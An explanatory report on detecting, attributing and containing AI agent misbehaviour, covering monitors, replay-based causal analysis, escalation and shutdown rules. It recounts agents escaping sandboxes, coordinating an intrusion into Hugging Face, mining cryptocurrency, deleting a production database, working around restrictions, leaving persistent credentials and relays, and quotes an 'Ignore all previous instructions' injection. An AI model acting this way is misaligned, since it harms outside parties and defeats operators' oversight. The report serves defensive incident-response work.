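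The monitor can also pick up signs of a test. Griffin and colleagues found that planted transcripts may contain traces of how researchers made them, such as reasoning about a "side task" that doesn't appear in the instructions shown to the monitor, and that these traces affected the monitor's verdicts. A monitor might catch a planted case because of the odd phrase and miss the same behavior without it.

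As a precaution, testers can mix planted cases with real runs and have another model try to tell them apart. If it does much better than chance, the monitor may be able to as well, and the testers should remove whatever made the planted cases recognizable. Replays of real incidents are less likely to have this flaw, because nobody staged the behavior.

### The US guidance and outside testing

NIST, NSA and CISA make validating and securing monitors one of the ten practices in their voluntary October guidance, separate from monitoring itself. They recommend that both people and AI systems attack an organization's control measures before it relies on them, but would restrict the AI systems to tests where actions outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems. That limit is sensible, since agents left two such tests over the summer. The guidance also calls for drills that cover detection,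 response, recovery and reporting, and for partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators.

Independent testers could check things that a miss rate doesn't measure. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. The first claim is that the monitors cover every internal use of the developer's agents. OpenAI would have failed that test in July, because its monitors did not cover ExploitGym. Other claims are that the monitors would detect a rogue agent and that the developer can trust the monitors. Hobbhahn's organization, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

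Test results also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A miss rate measured on last year's agents may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed. An operator should repeat the planted cases whenever it replaces the agent's model or the monitor's, and generate new attempts with the new agent instead of reusing old transcripts.

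## Tracing misbehavior to the agent, hostile input, a user or an intruder

Even a correct alert doesn't show who or what caused the event. Suppose a firewall flags a connection from a company's build server to an unfamiliar address while an AI agent is working on that server. The agent may have made the connection on its own initiative, followed an instruction hidden in a web page, or done what its user asked. An intruder may have logged in with a stolen credential and made the connection. Or a newly installed program may have been checking for updates at an address that nobody had put on the approved list.

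The firewall record could look the same in all five cases, but the repairs have little in common.

| Cause | What other records may show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acting uninstructed | A tool call that led to the connection, with nothing in the task or inputs asking for it | Restrict or withdraw the model and check its other runs |
| Prompt injection | The same tool call, after the agent read text asking for it | Remove the text everywhere agents can read it, and limit what they can do after reading outside material |
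| User's request | The same tool call, after a message from the user | Talk to the user; change the policy or the permissions |
| Stolen credential | Activity under the agent's account with no matching tool call | Revoke the credential and find out how the thief got it |
| Plain fault | An ordinary program making the connection, often on machines without agents too | Correct the configuration |

A wrong diagnosis can leave the cause of misbehavior in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory. It cites a study in which the effects of poisoned shared memory looked like model misalignment. Retraining would not fix that problem, because the model would still read the poisoned memory.

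Security teams may also look for an attacker when there isn't one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 public reports of agent incidents. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with the live site. The true share of attacks could be somewhat higher, since a well-hidden injection would look like an accident. Still, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sensibly lists harm without any attack among the possible causes, so that investigators don't treat every incident as adversarial.

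### The US definition of a control incident

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an incident in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

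A footnote gives two examples of instructed actions: those caused by a prompt injection, and those of a backdoored model, which someone has intentionally trained to misbehave under certain conditions. The guidance does not treat such actions as the "primary cause" of a control incident. That wording seems to leave room for mixed cases, such as an agent that follows an injected instruction and then goes well beyond it.

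The definition doesn't depend on motive, so the PocketOS deletion appears to qualify even though the agent was apparently trying to fix a credential problem. The word "implicit" matters in the AI Security Institute's case because nobody had specifically told those agents to leave real people and projects alone.

The guidance calls an incident a control incident when an AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or its data is the target. The July attack was both, since it came from OpenAI's agents and targeted Hugging Face's servers. A control incident can occur without a cybersecurity incident, for example if an agent makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery in a way its operator didn't allow.

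An earlier NIST proposal classified incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, separated attacks on AI, with the AI as the "object", from harm through misuse or malfunction, with the AI as the "subject". A criminal's instructions and an agent's own mistake therefore fall into the same category. The October definition is more useful to an investigator because it separates those two cases, which need different repairs.

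It is less clear about users. An employee usually acts for the operator, but a customer who uses a company's public assistant does not, and might ask for something the company forbids without being adversarial. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Matching the event to a run

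An investigator can start by comparing the time of the event with the trajectories of the agents running at that time. Alibaba's ROME team did this after initially treating its firewall alerts as a conventional security incident.

*Let It Flow*, published in December 2025, reports that an AI agent called ROME opened a remote-access tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks required neither action. The timing helped trace the suspicious traffic to the agent, because the traffic coincided with ROME's tool calls. A misconfigured network setting should cause trouble whenever the affected software runs, and an outside intruder has no reason to keep to an agent's schedule.

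On a busy server, traffic that coincides with agents running code can be weak evidence that they caused it. If agents are running code 90% of the time, ten unrelated bursts of traffic have a 35% chance of all falling within those periods. If agents run code only 10% of the time, the chance is one in ten billion. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how much of the time agents were running code, but the tool calls in the model logs are stronger evidence than the timing.

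The evidence that the agent made the connections is therefore good, but the evidence that nothing had instructed it to is weaker. The paper rules out the task prompts and attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention searching the other material the agent read or doing a replay. The team had built training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and a file in one of them could in principle have contained a hostile instruction, though that is not very likely because the violations recurred across several runs. ROME probably meets the October definition, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

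### Identity, task and permissions

The investigator next establishes which identity acted by looking up the credential, the machine it was used from and the process that used it. If the agent's token was active but no tool call explains the activity, theft is a serious possibility. The activity could also come from a background process that kept running after an earlier tool call ended, so the investigator also has to trace the process to whatever started it.

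The labels in an agent's records can mislead. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines the files that OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant, leaves on disk. OpenClaw can delegate work to a subagent, whose transcript labels the delegated task as a message from the user. An investigator who read only that transcript would blame a person for an instruction that another agent wrote. OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs, so an action with no recent request behind it may come from a job the user set up weeks earlier.

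Some of these links disappear quickly. OpenClaw can delete an entry from its register of subagent runs as soon as the run finishes, and by default it deletes every entry within about an hour of creating it. The subagent's transcript often survives longer and may still identify the parent agent.

The investigator then reads the task and the permissions, and asks separately whether the agent could take the action and whether anyone wanted it to. *Foundations for Investigations* sorts actions into four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, and indeterminate. The last class is useful because investigators would otherwise have to guess.

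### Searching the inputs

If the task doesn't explain the action, the investigator searches everything the agent read for text that does, including web pages, files, emails, tool descriptions and tool results. The investigator also searches the agent's memory because, as Chu points out, a document from one session can influence another weeks later. A search limited to the run in which the agent misbehaved would miss that document.

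The source of the text may be a reputable company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cloud provider had been sending agents prompts designed to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. Alibaba Cloud says it will stop. An investigator who checked only unfamiliar websites would have missed these prompts. It is also debatable whether a provider trying to prevent abuse is an "adversarial source" under the US definition.

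Software can narrow the search for the cause. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that scores each sentence an agent read by its influence on a later action. In one test case, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project, and the assistant then sent private address data to an outsider. The highest-scoring sentence was an instruction in the email that began "Ignore all previous instructions". This was an easy case because a person would also have spotted that sentence.

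Finding a hostile instruction doesn't prove that the agent followed it. The agent may have ignored the text or started misbehaving before reading it. The order of events in the trajectory can show whether the misbehavior came first. *AI Forensics* similarly treats the results of such techniques as indicators rather than proof of cause.

### Replaying the run

To test directly whether a suspect input caused the misbehavior, the investigator rebuilds the agent's situation, reruns it with and without that input, and compares how often the misbehavior occurs. The replay should use the same model version and the recorded tool results, and should block real effects so that testing a data leak, for example, doesn't cause another leak.

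Investigators would learn very little from a single replay in each condition. *Foundations for Investigations* found that repeating the same action under fixed conditions did not leave identical traces. An agent asked for a reminder might create a scheduled job in one run and edit a settings file in another. The paper attributes this to partial randomness in the model's output, slight variations in the material assembled for the model, and outside services responding differently each time.

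In a hypothetical case, an agent summarizing supplier invoices uploads a file to an unknown address. The investigator suspects one supplier's document and replays the task 20 times with it and 20 times without it.

| Condition | Runs with the upload | Runs without the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Document included | 14 | 6 |
| Document removed | 1 | 19 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so large a difference arising by chance. If the document had no effect, the 15 runs with uploads would be a random selection from the 40. The probability that at least 14 of them would fall in the first group is

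p = [C(20,14) × C(20,1) + C(20,15) × C(20,0)] / C(40,15)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This comes to about 0.00002, or one in 51,000, so chance is a very poor explanation. The document raised the upload rate by 65 percentage points in this sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 81 points.

The replay shows that including the document makes the upload much more likely in this setup, but not that the document was hostile. The document may contain an innocent link that the agent misunderstood, or removing the document may have made the task so short that the agent never reached the upload step. A better comparison would keep the document and remove only the suspicious sentence.

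The replay also cannot prove what caused the upload in the original run. If the replays match the original conditions, and the document never prevents an upload that would otherwise occur, then about 13 of every 14 uploads made with the document would not have happened without it. This is strong evidence that the document caused the original upload, but the agent might have made it anyway. The single upload without the document also needs investigating. It might be a rare accident, but if the true rate is 5%, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would see about 50 uploads daily.

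Failing to reproduce the behavior in a few runs is weak evidence that the agent is not prone to it. Wang and colleagues calculate that the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20% after 15 harmless runs, and 11% after 30.

*AgentSentry* (2026) uses a finer comparison to defend agents against prompt injection while they work. It replays the agent's next decision in four versions, with the user's request either intact or masked and the tool result either raw or cleaned of suspicious content. If the agent still takes the action when the request is masked, but stops when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is the likely cause. If cleaning the result makes no difference, the investigator should look at the request or the model instead. Replaying a single decision also avoids a problem with full replays, in which the agent may take a new path that has no recorded tool results.

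Wang and colleagues applied the same logic to public incidents. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of another company, SaaStr, after the user had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission. According to the report, the deletion happened because development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers built two versions of the project, one that ran its tests on the production database and one that ran them on a temporary database. Current models wiped production data in about half the runs of the first version and in none of 15 runs of the second.

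This supports the report's explanation and suggests moving the database before retraining anything. But the researchers didn't have Replit's logs, so they showed only that the shared database can lead current models to cause this harm, not that it caused Replit's agent to do so. Across all their replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the blamed cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

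Some incidents may have no single cause. Wang and colleagues examined 208 harmful runs, and changing one thing at the first harmful step prevented the harm in 118 of them. In our invoice example, the upload might require both the document and a careless instruction from the user. Removing either would then stop the upload, so each could look like the sole cause.

### Other agents, vague instructions and shared accounts

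Some of the July agents acted on plans they had read on the message board. Replaying one of these runs without the board might stop the misbehavior, but it wouldn't show where the plans came from. If an agent wrote the messages unprompted, the group as a whole acted uninstructed, and the US definition covers groups of agents. If an agent copied them from a hostile web page, the cause is prompt injection. The trajectory of the agent that acted on the plan could look the same in both cases, so the investigator has to trace each message to its original author. Chu warns that one compromised subagent can spread malicious intent through a whole network of agents that trust one another.

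Vague instructions make it hard to separate what the user asked for from what the agent chose to do. If a user writes "do whatever it takes to get the tests passing" and the agent disables a security check, each is partly responsible. It can help to replay the task with an instruction that forbids changing the check. If the agent then leaves the check alone, better instructions may be enough. If it still disables the check, clearer wording won't fix the problem. The investigator should also replay the task with the user's original words, because added rules or hints can change the decision being tested.

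When an agent shares a user's account, the main obstacle to tracing its actions is missing records. Australia's government began an investigation in September 2026 because an agent from OpenAI had accessed its health portals. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. The portal's own log might show only a valid session belonging to a person. To tell the agent's actions from the user's, an investigator needs either a record of the agent's tool calls from the user's machine or a separate identity for the agent.

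The portal's operator would have neither. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which the affected party sees the harmful interaction but has no direct way to connect it to the responsible operator. Hugging Face was in this position until it compared evidence with OpenAI. *AI Forensics* adds that a regulator without access to the model may be able to show that the model behaves harmfully, but can't independently tell whether the model or its inputs are the cause.

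### Why containment should come first

Finding the cause can take days, and the harm may continue in the meantime. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in the hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop them. Blocking the connection, pausing the run and suspending the credential make sense under any of the five causes. If the user had a good reason for the upload, the company loses some working time, but that is much less harmful than waiting while someone steals data.

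NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity once the operator detects an incident or near miss. Following this too literally could delay the response, because a team can't be sure that an event is a control incident until it has ruled out that someone instructed the agent to act. The trigger should therefore be an event that sensors can observe, such as an evaluation machine contacting an unapproved address. The guidance also recommends a written policy with planned responses to defined scenarios, which could include such triggers.

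The same applies if the agent belongs to someone else. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued guidance in December 2026 on defending against attacks that use AI. A team has reason to act quickly even before it knows whether it is dealing with its own agent or an intruder's.

Acting early also risks stopping too much. Japan AISI, the counterpart of the UK institute, warns that a company that can't see why an AI system acted, or how far the effects reach, may suspend far more than it needs to. A team can usually start by suspending the run, its credential and its connections, then widen the response if other runs show the same behavior. It should save the agent's memory, settings and temporary files before deleting anything, since a replay depends on them.

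## Escalation, pausing and shutdown

To contain an agent quickly, a company needs someone who sees the alert and has the authority to act on it. The company must decide in advance who that is, what happens if that person doesn't answer, and who may restart the agent. OpenAI began rewriting its rules on these points after the July attack, but by late August 2026 only some of the new rules were in force.

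### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

When its chain-of-thought monitors flag concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, who may end the experiments involved. If responders can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the monitor flags it.

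| Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes | In force, as a goal |
| Page responders at any hour for the most severe alerts | In force |
| Let paged responders end experiments | In force |
| Pause unless responders establish a false positive within 30 minutes | In force, as an expectation |
| End an evaluation automatically if nobody responds | Being built |
| Halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type | Being built |
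| Define which behaviors require escalation, and how far | Being developed |
| Specify who may pause, isolate, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Being developed |

The pause rule is the most important change, because responders now need a reason to let an agent continue rather than a reason to stop it. But its effect depends on what they count as a false positive. The June 27 alert correctly reported a port sweep, so on a strict reading the rule would have required a pause. If responders may also call an alert false because they have an innocent-sounding explanation for it, they could repeat the June decision and still follow the rule.

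OpenAI also describes the pause rule only for its chain-of-thought monitors, but the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from a conventional cybersecurity tool. OpenAI's planned escalation framework is supposed to cover "security signals" too, but until it is finished, it is unclear whether an alert from such a tool would start the 30-minute limit.

### Deciding how serious an alert is

NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale for control incidents to future work, but suggest that severity could depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems.

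A scale based mainly on damage would give low scores to early warnings. The port sweep, for example, came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework will instead start from behavior, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. What responders found on June 27 would probably have scored high by these criteria.

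When NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance also includes incidents that affect no external party. A company that relied on the announcement might not escalate a case where an agent had taken over an internal server but not yet used it.

The top of any scale should cover loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) used the term this way and called for comprehensive emergency protocols a year before the July attack.

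OpenAI is also setting thresholds for misbehavior during training. Depending on severity, it will contain the problem immediately, correct it while training continues, or correct it before the next run. Waiting until the next run is the riskiest option, because a model that finishes training under faulty conditions may keep what it learned, as OpenAI's research model seems to have done.

### When nobody answers

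Paging software normally calls one person, waits, and then calls the next. Suppose a company has three people on call and each answers within ten minutes 90% of the time. If their absences are independent, all three will miss one page in 1,000. But they may well all be unavailable on a holiday weekend, and a fault in the paging software would affect all three.

The company therefore needs a default for when it gets no answer, because without one the agent continues. OpenAI's planned automatic termination would stop the agent instead, although OpenAI has said only that the wait will be "a short period of time".

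A timer of this kind should keep running until someone makes a decision. If tapping "acknowledge" on a phone cancels it, a half-asleep responder can leave the agent running by accident. The timer and the paging system also have to be out of the agent's reach. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents obtained sensor credentials for the company's own monitoring tool on July 19.

As a rough estimate, even a timer set to the full hour that OpenAI's new limits allow would have triggered a pause by about 13:03 UTC that day, more than four hours before responders began stopping runs. The pause would have come before agents gained full control of one of the machines behind Artifactory, though they may already have read some of the stored secrets.

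### Graded responses

Responders have options far short of a full shutdown. A narrower response interrupts less legitimate work but leaves more running.

| Response | What it costs | What it preserves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | A delay at that step | The whole run | The agent's other work, including attempts at the same goal by another route |
| Revoke credentials | Every job that shares them fails | Files, memory and running programs | Anything that needs no credential or uses a different one |
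| Freeze the run | Lost time; open connections may expire | Files, memory and the chance to resume | Other runs, and anything the agent started on other systems |
| Stop every run of the model | All work in progress, possibly with changes half made | The same as a freeze, unless someone deletes the machines | Accounts and programs that agents left elsewhere |

The least disruptive response is to hold the action, so that the scaffolding doesn't run the tool call until a person or a second model approves it. This works well if the agent has made an honest mistake, but a persistent agent may look for another way to reach its goal, as one did on July 9 after OpenAI's network controls had blocked it.

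Revoking a credential limits the agent on every system that accepts it, but also disrupts any other jobs that share it. At OpenAI, many research workloads used one Artifactory credential, so revoking it would have stopped them all from installing software. Revocation can also take time to work, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date and will accept a revoked token until it expires.

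An operator can easily stop an agent between steps, because the model does nothing until the scaffolding sends it the next prompt. Commands that the agent has already started will keep running, so the operator also has to freeze the container or virtual machine they run in. A memory snapshot then preserves data that would be lost if the operator killed the process, such as any encryption keys or scripts that the agent never saved to disk.

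*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends preserving evidence before a preferred explanation can "harden into the official account". Responders would secure the logs, record the versions of the model and the evaluation, restrict access, and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. When OpenAI took the Artifactory server offline on July 5, it kept the storage, which probably helped it establish later that agents had first written a file there on April 20, three weeks before the first message-board post.

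Stopping every run of a model makes sense if the suspicious behavior may come from the model itself or if its copies may be working together. It is also the response most likely to cause damage. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases may leave some in both and others in neither. The operator can reduce this risk by designing long tasks with safe stopping points, for example after each batch of records.

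A customer that uses a model through an API can stop its own agents, but only the vendor can withdraw the model from everyone. The customer therefore needs to know whom to call at the vendor.

### When the activity outlives the process

Agents can leave behind credentials and programs that keep working after the run that created them ends. On July 9, agents obtained access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year. On May 26, according to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated research workload set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's public hosting service and used it to reach other sites. Deleting the agents' sandbox would not have shut down the relay, because it was running on another company's computers.

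Other agents can also carry on the work. Once an agent had posted the Hugging Face credentials to the message board, any reader of the board could use them. The main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early July 12, but agents took administrator control of Artifactory again the next day.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to map such channels before an incident, paying particular attention to copies of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to unmonitored inference (running the model). An agent with access to an unmonitored copy of a model could start new agents that the operator's controls don't cover. If it moved the weights to an outside machine, the operator couldn't stop that copy without help from whoever runs the machine.

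AWS recommends a similar inventory for ordinary company systems. It would list each system's service accounts, API keys and delegation tokens, and which services trust one another. With this list, a responder can look up what a suspicious agent could have used instead of having to work it out while the agent may still be active.

If responders revoke one agent's credential while fifty other agents are running, the others may notice and switch to different credentials. It is safer to freeze all the linked runs first, at about the same time, and then revoke the credentials and remove accounts and scheduled jobs. Responders can then watch for attempts to use the revoked credentials, which would suggest that something is still running.

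### Automatic stopping and false stops

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing. Painter said the companies cite the volume of data as the reason (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). People can't read all of it, but they can still decide how to respond to the most serious alerts. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favored combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

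Automatic stopping is easiest to justify when harm would happen quickly and a pause would disrupt little. The inequality used earlier for reviewing an alert, p × H > C, also applies to pausing. Here p is still the probability that the alert is true, H is the harm a pause would prevent, and C is the disruption the pause would cause.

Suppose an investigation takes three hours, and a harmful agent would do $500,000 of damage in that time. If the agent is running an evaluation and pausing it costs $2,000 an hour, the pause costs $6,000 and is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the agent is harmful, exceeds 1.2%, so even a detector whose alerts are mostly false could justify it. If the agent processes payments and an outage costs $100,000 an hour, p would have to exceed 60%. If holding only the agent's large transfers would cost $5,000 and prevent half the damage, that would be worthwhile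 whenever p exceeds 2%.

A company shouldn't have one shutdown rule for all its agents, because stopping an agent that controls a hospital's supply orders or a factory's cooling system may be more dangerous than letting it continue for ten minutes under close supervision. AWS suggests preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. For critical work, the company also needs a fallback, such as an older program or staff who can take over, because without one people may not dare to stop the agent.

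The scope of an automatic stop matters more than its accuracy. If a company has 10,000 harmless runs a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.01% of them, it will get one false alarm a day on average. Freezing one run per alarm would cause little disruption, but stopping every run of the model would shut down the whole fleet on about 63% of days (1 − 0.9999^10,000). A company could reasonably let software freeze single runs and revoke short-lived tokens, but require a person to approve a stop of the entire fleet unless several independent detectors agree.

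An outsider who can plant text where an agent will read it might also provoke behavior that triggers an automatic stop, and so interrupt a competitor's work. Human review helps prevent this, but human judgment isn't reliably better than an automatic rule. A simple rule that paused any evaluation sweeping the internal network would have stopped the run that OpenAI's responders let continue on June 27.

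### Who may pause and who may restart

Security and alignment specialists would each have understood part of what was happening in June. If the two groups have separate alert queues, each may close its part of the case as minor.

OpenAI plans to add a misalignment protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will name the teams that must take part. A shared escalation path needs a single incident record that both groups can search. With such a record, the June 27 responders could have found the late-May observation of agents reaching the internet, if someone had entered it. The drawback is that each group will also see alerts that mean little to it.

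The team running an experiment should be consulted, because it knows best what the agents are supposed to do, but it should not make the decision alone. A pause affects that team most, through lost computing time and missed deadlines, so it has an incentive to accept a harmless explanation. Involving independent people isn't enough by itself, though, because the on-call responders on June 27 also favored continuing.

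One sensible arrangement is to let any of the responsible teams pause an agent but require all of them to approve a restart. A mistaken pause wastes some time, but no single team can end a justified one. Restarts will be slower, and an overcautious team could block useful work for weeks, so someone senior has to be able to settle disputes.

Johnson reports that the US guidance calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This suits restarts much better than pauses, because few executives could be found and properly briefed within 30 minutes on a Sunday, and responders shouldn't have to wait for them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could also set conditions for a restart. Both are part of the governance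 process that reviewed the repairs after July, but OpenAI has yet to specify who must approve a restart after a misalignment incident.

### Checking the repairs before a restart

One of the guidance's ten practices, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", covers recovery. OpenAI's July 7 restart shows why verification needs to be thorough. The first attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, so a quick test would have suggested that the repairs worked, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

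A better check would let capable agents look for a way out under close monitoring, then restart the work in stages. Suppose one run in 50 would find a hole in the new defenses. A first batch of 50 runs has a 64% chance of including at least one such run, and a batch of 200 has a 98% chance. Either batch could reveal the hole with far fewer agents than the tens of thousands OpenAI started at once. But a small batch may miss problems that appear only when many agents share what they find, so the operator should keep monitoring closely as the numbers grow.

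Verification also has to cover whatever made the agents misbehave. If the cause lies in the model's training, the tendency to misbehave will remain after the operator patches the server, even though one opportunity is gone. The operator can rerun the original task with the same model in the repaired environment and check whether the agent still looks for a way around the limits.

Outside reviewers could make the result more credible. Johnson reports complaints that AI companies depend too much on a small group of little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. In this case OpenAI used both, as it also hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. A security firm is better placed to establish whether an intruder still has access, while a group like METR is better placed to judge whether the model would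 try again.

### What the US guidance asks for

The October guidance is voluntary. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. It divides its ten practices into preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Much of the work of stopping an agent is done before an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. Johnson describes "shut down policies" that determine when a company should take a model or a test offline. Writing these policies in advance matters because responders who have to set a threshold during an incident will be under pressure to choose one that lets the work continue.

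In the response stage, organizations should collect, retain and analyze evidence, and mitigate and shut down undesired activity. These goals can conflict, since deleting a compromised machine stops an agent quickly but also destroys the best record of what it did. Freezing the machine usually achieves both goals. If freezing fails, stopping the harm should come first.

Under the guidance, organizations at the reporting stage should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also have a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which may be the only way a company learns about harm its own sensors missed. Staff who read those reports need to be able to page the same responders that an internal alert would. Otherwise, a victim's message about an attack in progress may wait in a general inbox over the weekend.

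Official work is still at an early stage. In November, NIST published the findings of a workshop held on May 14, two months before the Hugging Face attack. More than 400 participants from government, industry and academia discussed gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organizations involved. NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incident response, and to look at new resources for model developers. It also lists evidence collection and information sharing as areas for further work. For most companies, the SP 800-61 update may matter more than the October guidance, because their security teams already use the general guide and may never read a document about training superintelligence.

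### Telling the people affected

In a December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some force. The guidance is addressed to the organizations that run the agents. It asks them to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to be told anything. A victim may also not know whose agent was involved. Hugging Face, for example, could have made little use of an inbound reporting channel at OpenAI until it knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

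OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection on July 20, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents had also run their own code in a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud provider, on July 9, and had used exposed credentials from other organizations while preparing the attack. An operator that waits until it fully understands an incident leaves such organizations less time to revoke credentials and check their own logs. A short first notice could contain only the times, accounts and addresses involved, with an explanation to follow.

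Delay can be a problem even when the damage is small. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

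Anthropic was describing the harm that occurred, while the police had reason to care about the harm a false lead in a murder case could do to an investigation, or to an innocent person named in it. Usually only the recipient can tell how a false report has been used, so an operator shouldn't decide on its own that an outside action was too trivial to mention.

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This response is broad, but it removes one kind of access and lets the model keep working. Evaluations that need real websites have to stop or use copies, which may make them less realistic. The suspension also protects outsiders, who never agreed to take part in the tests, while the company improves its monitoring.
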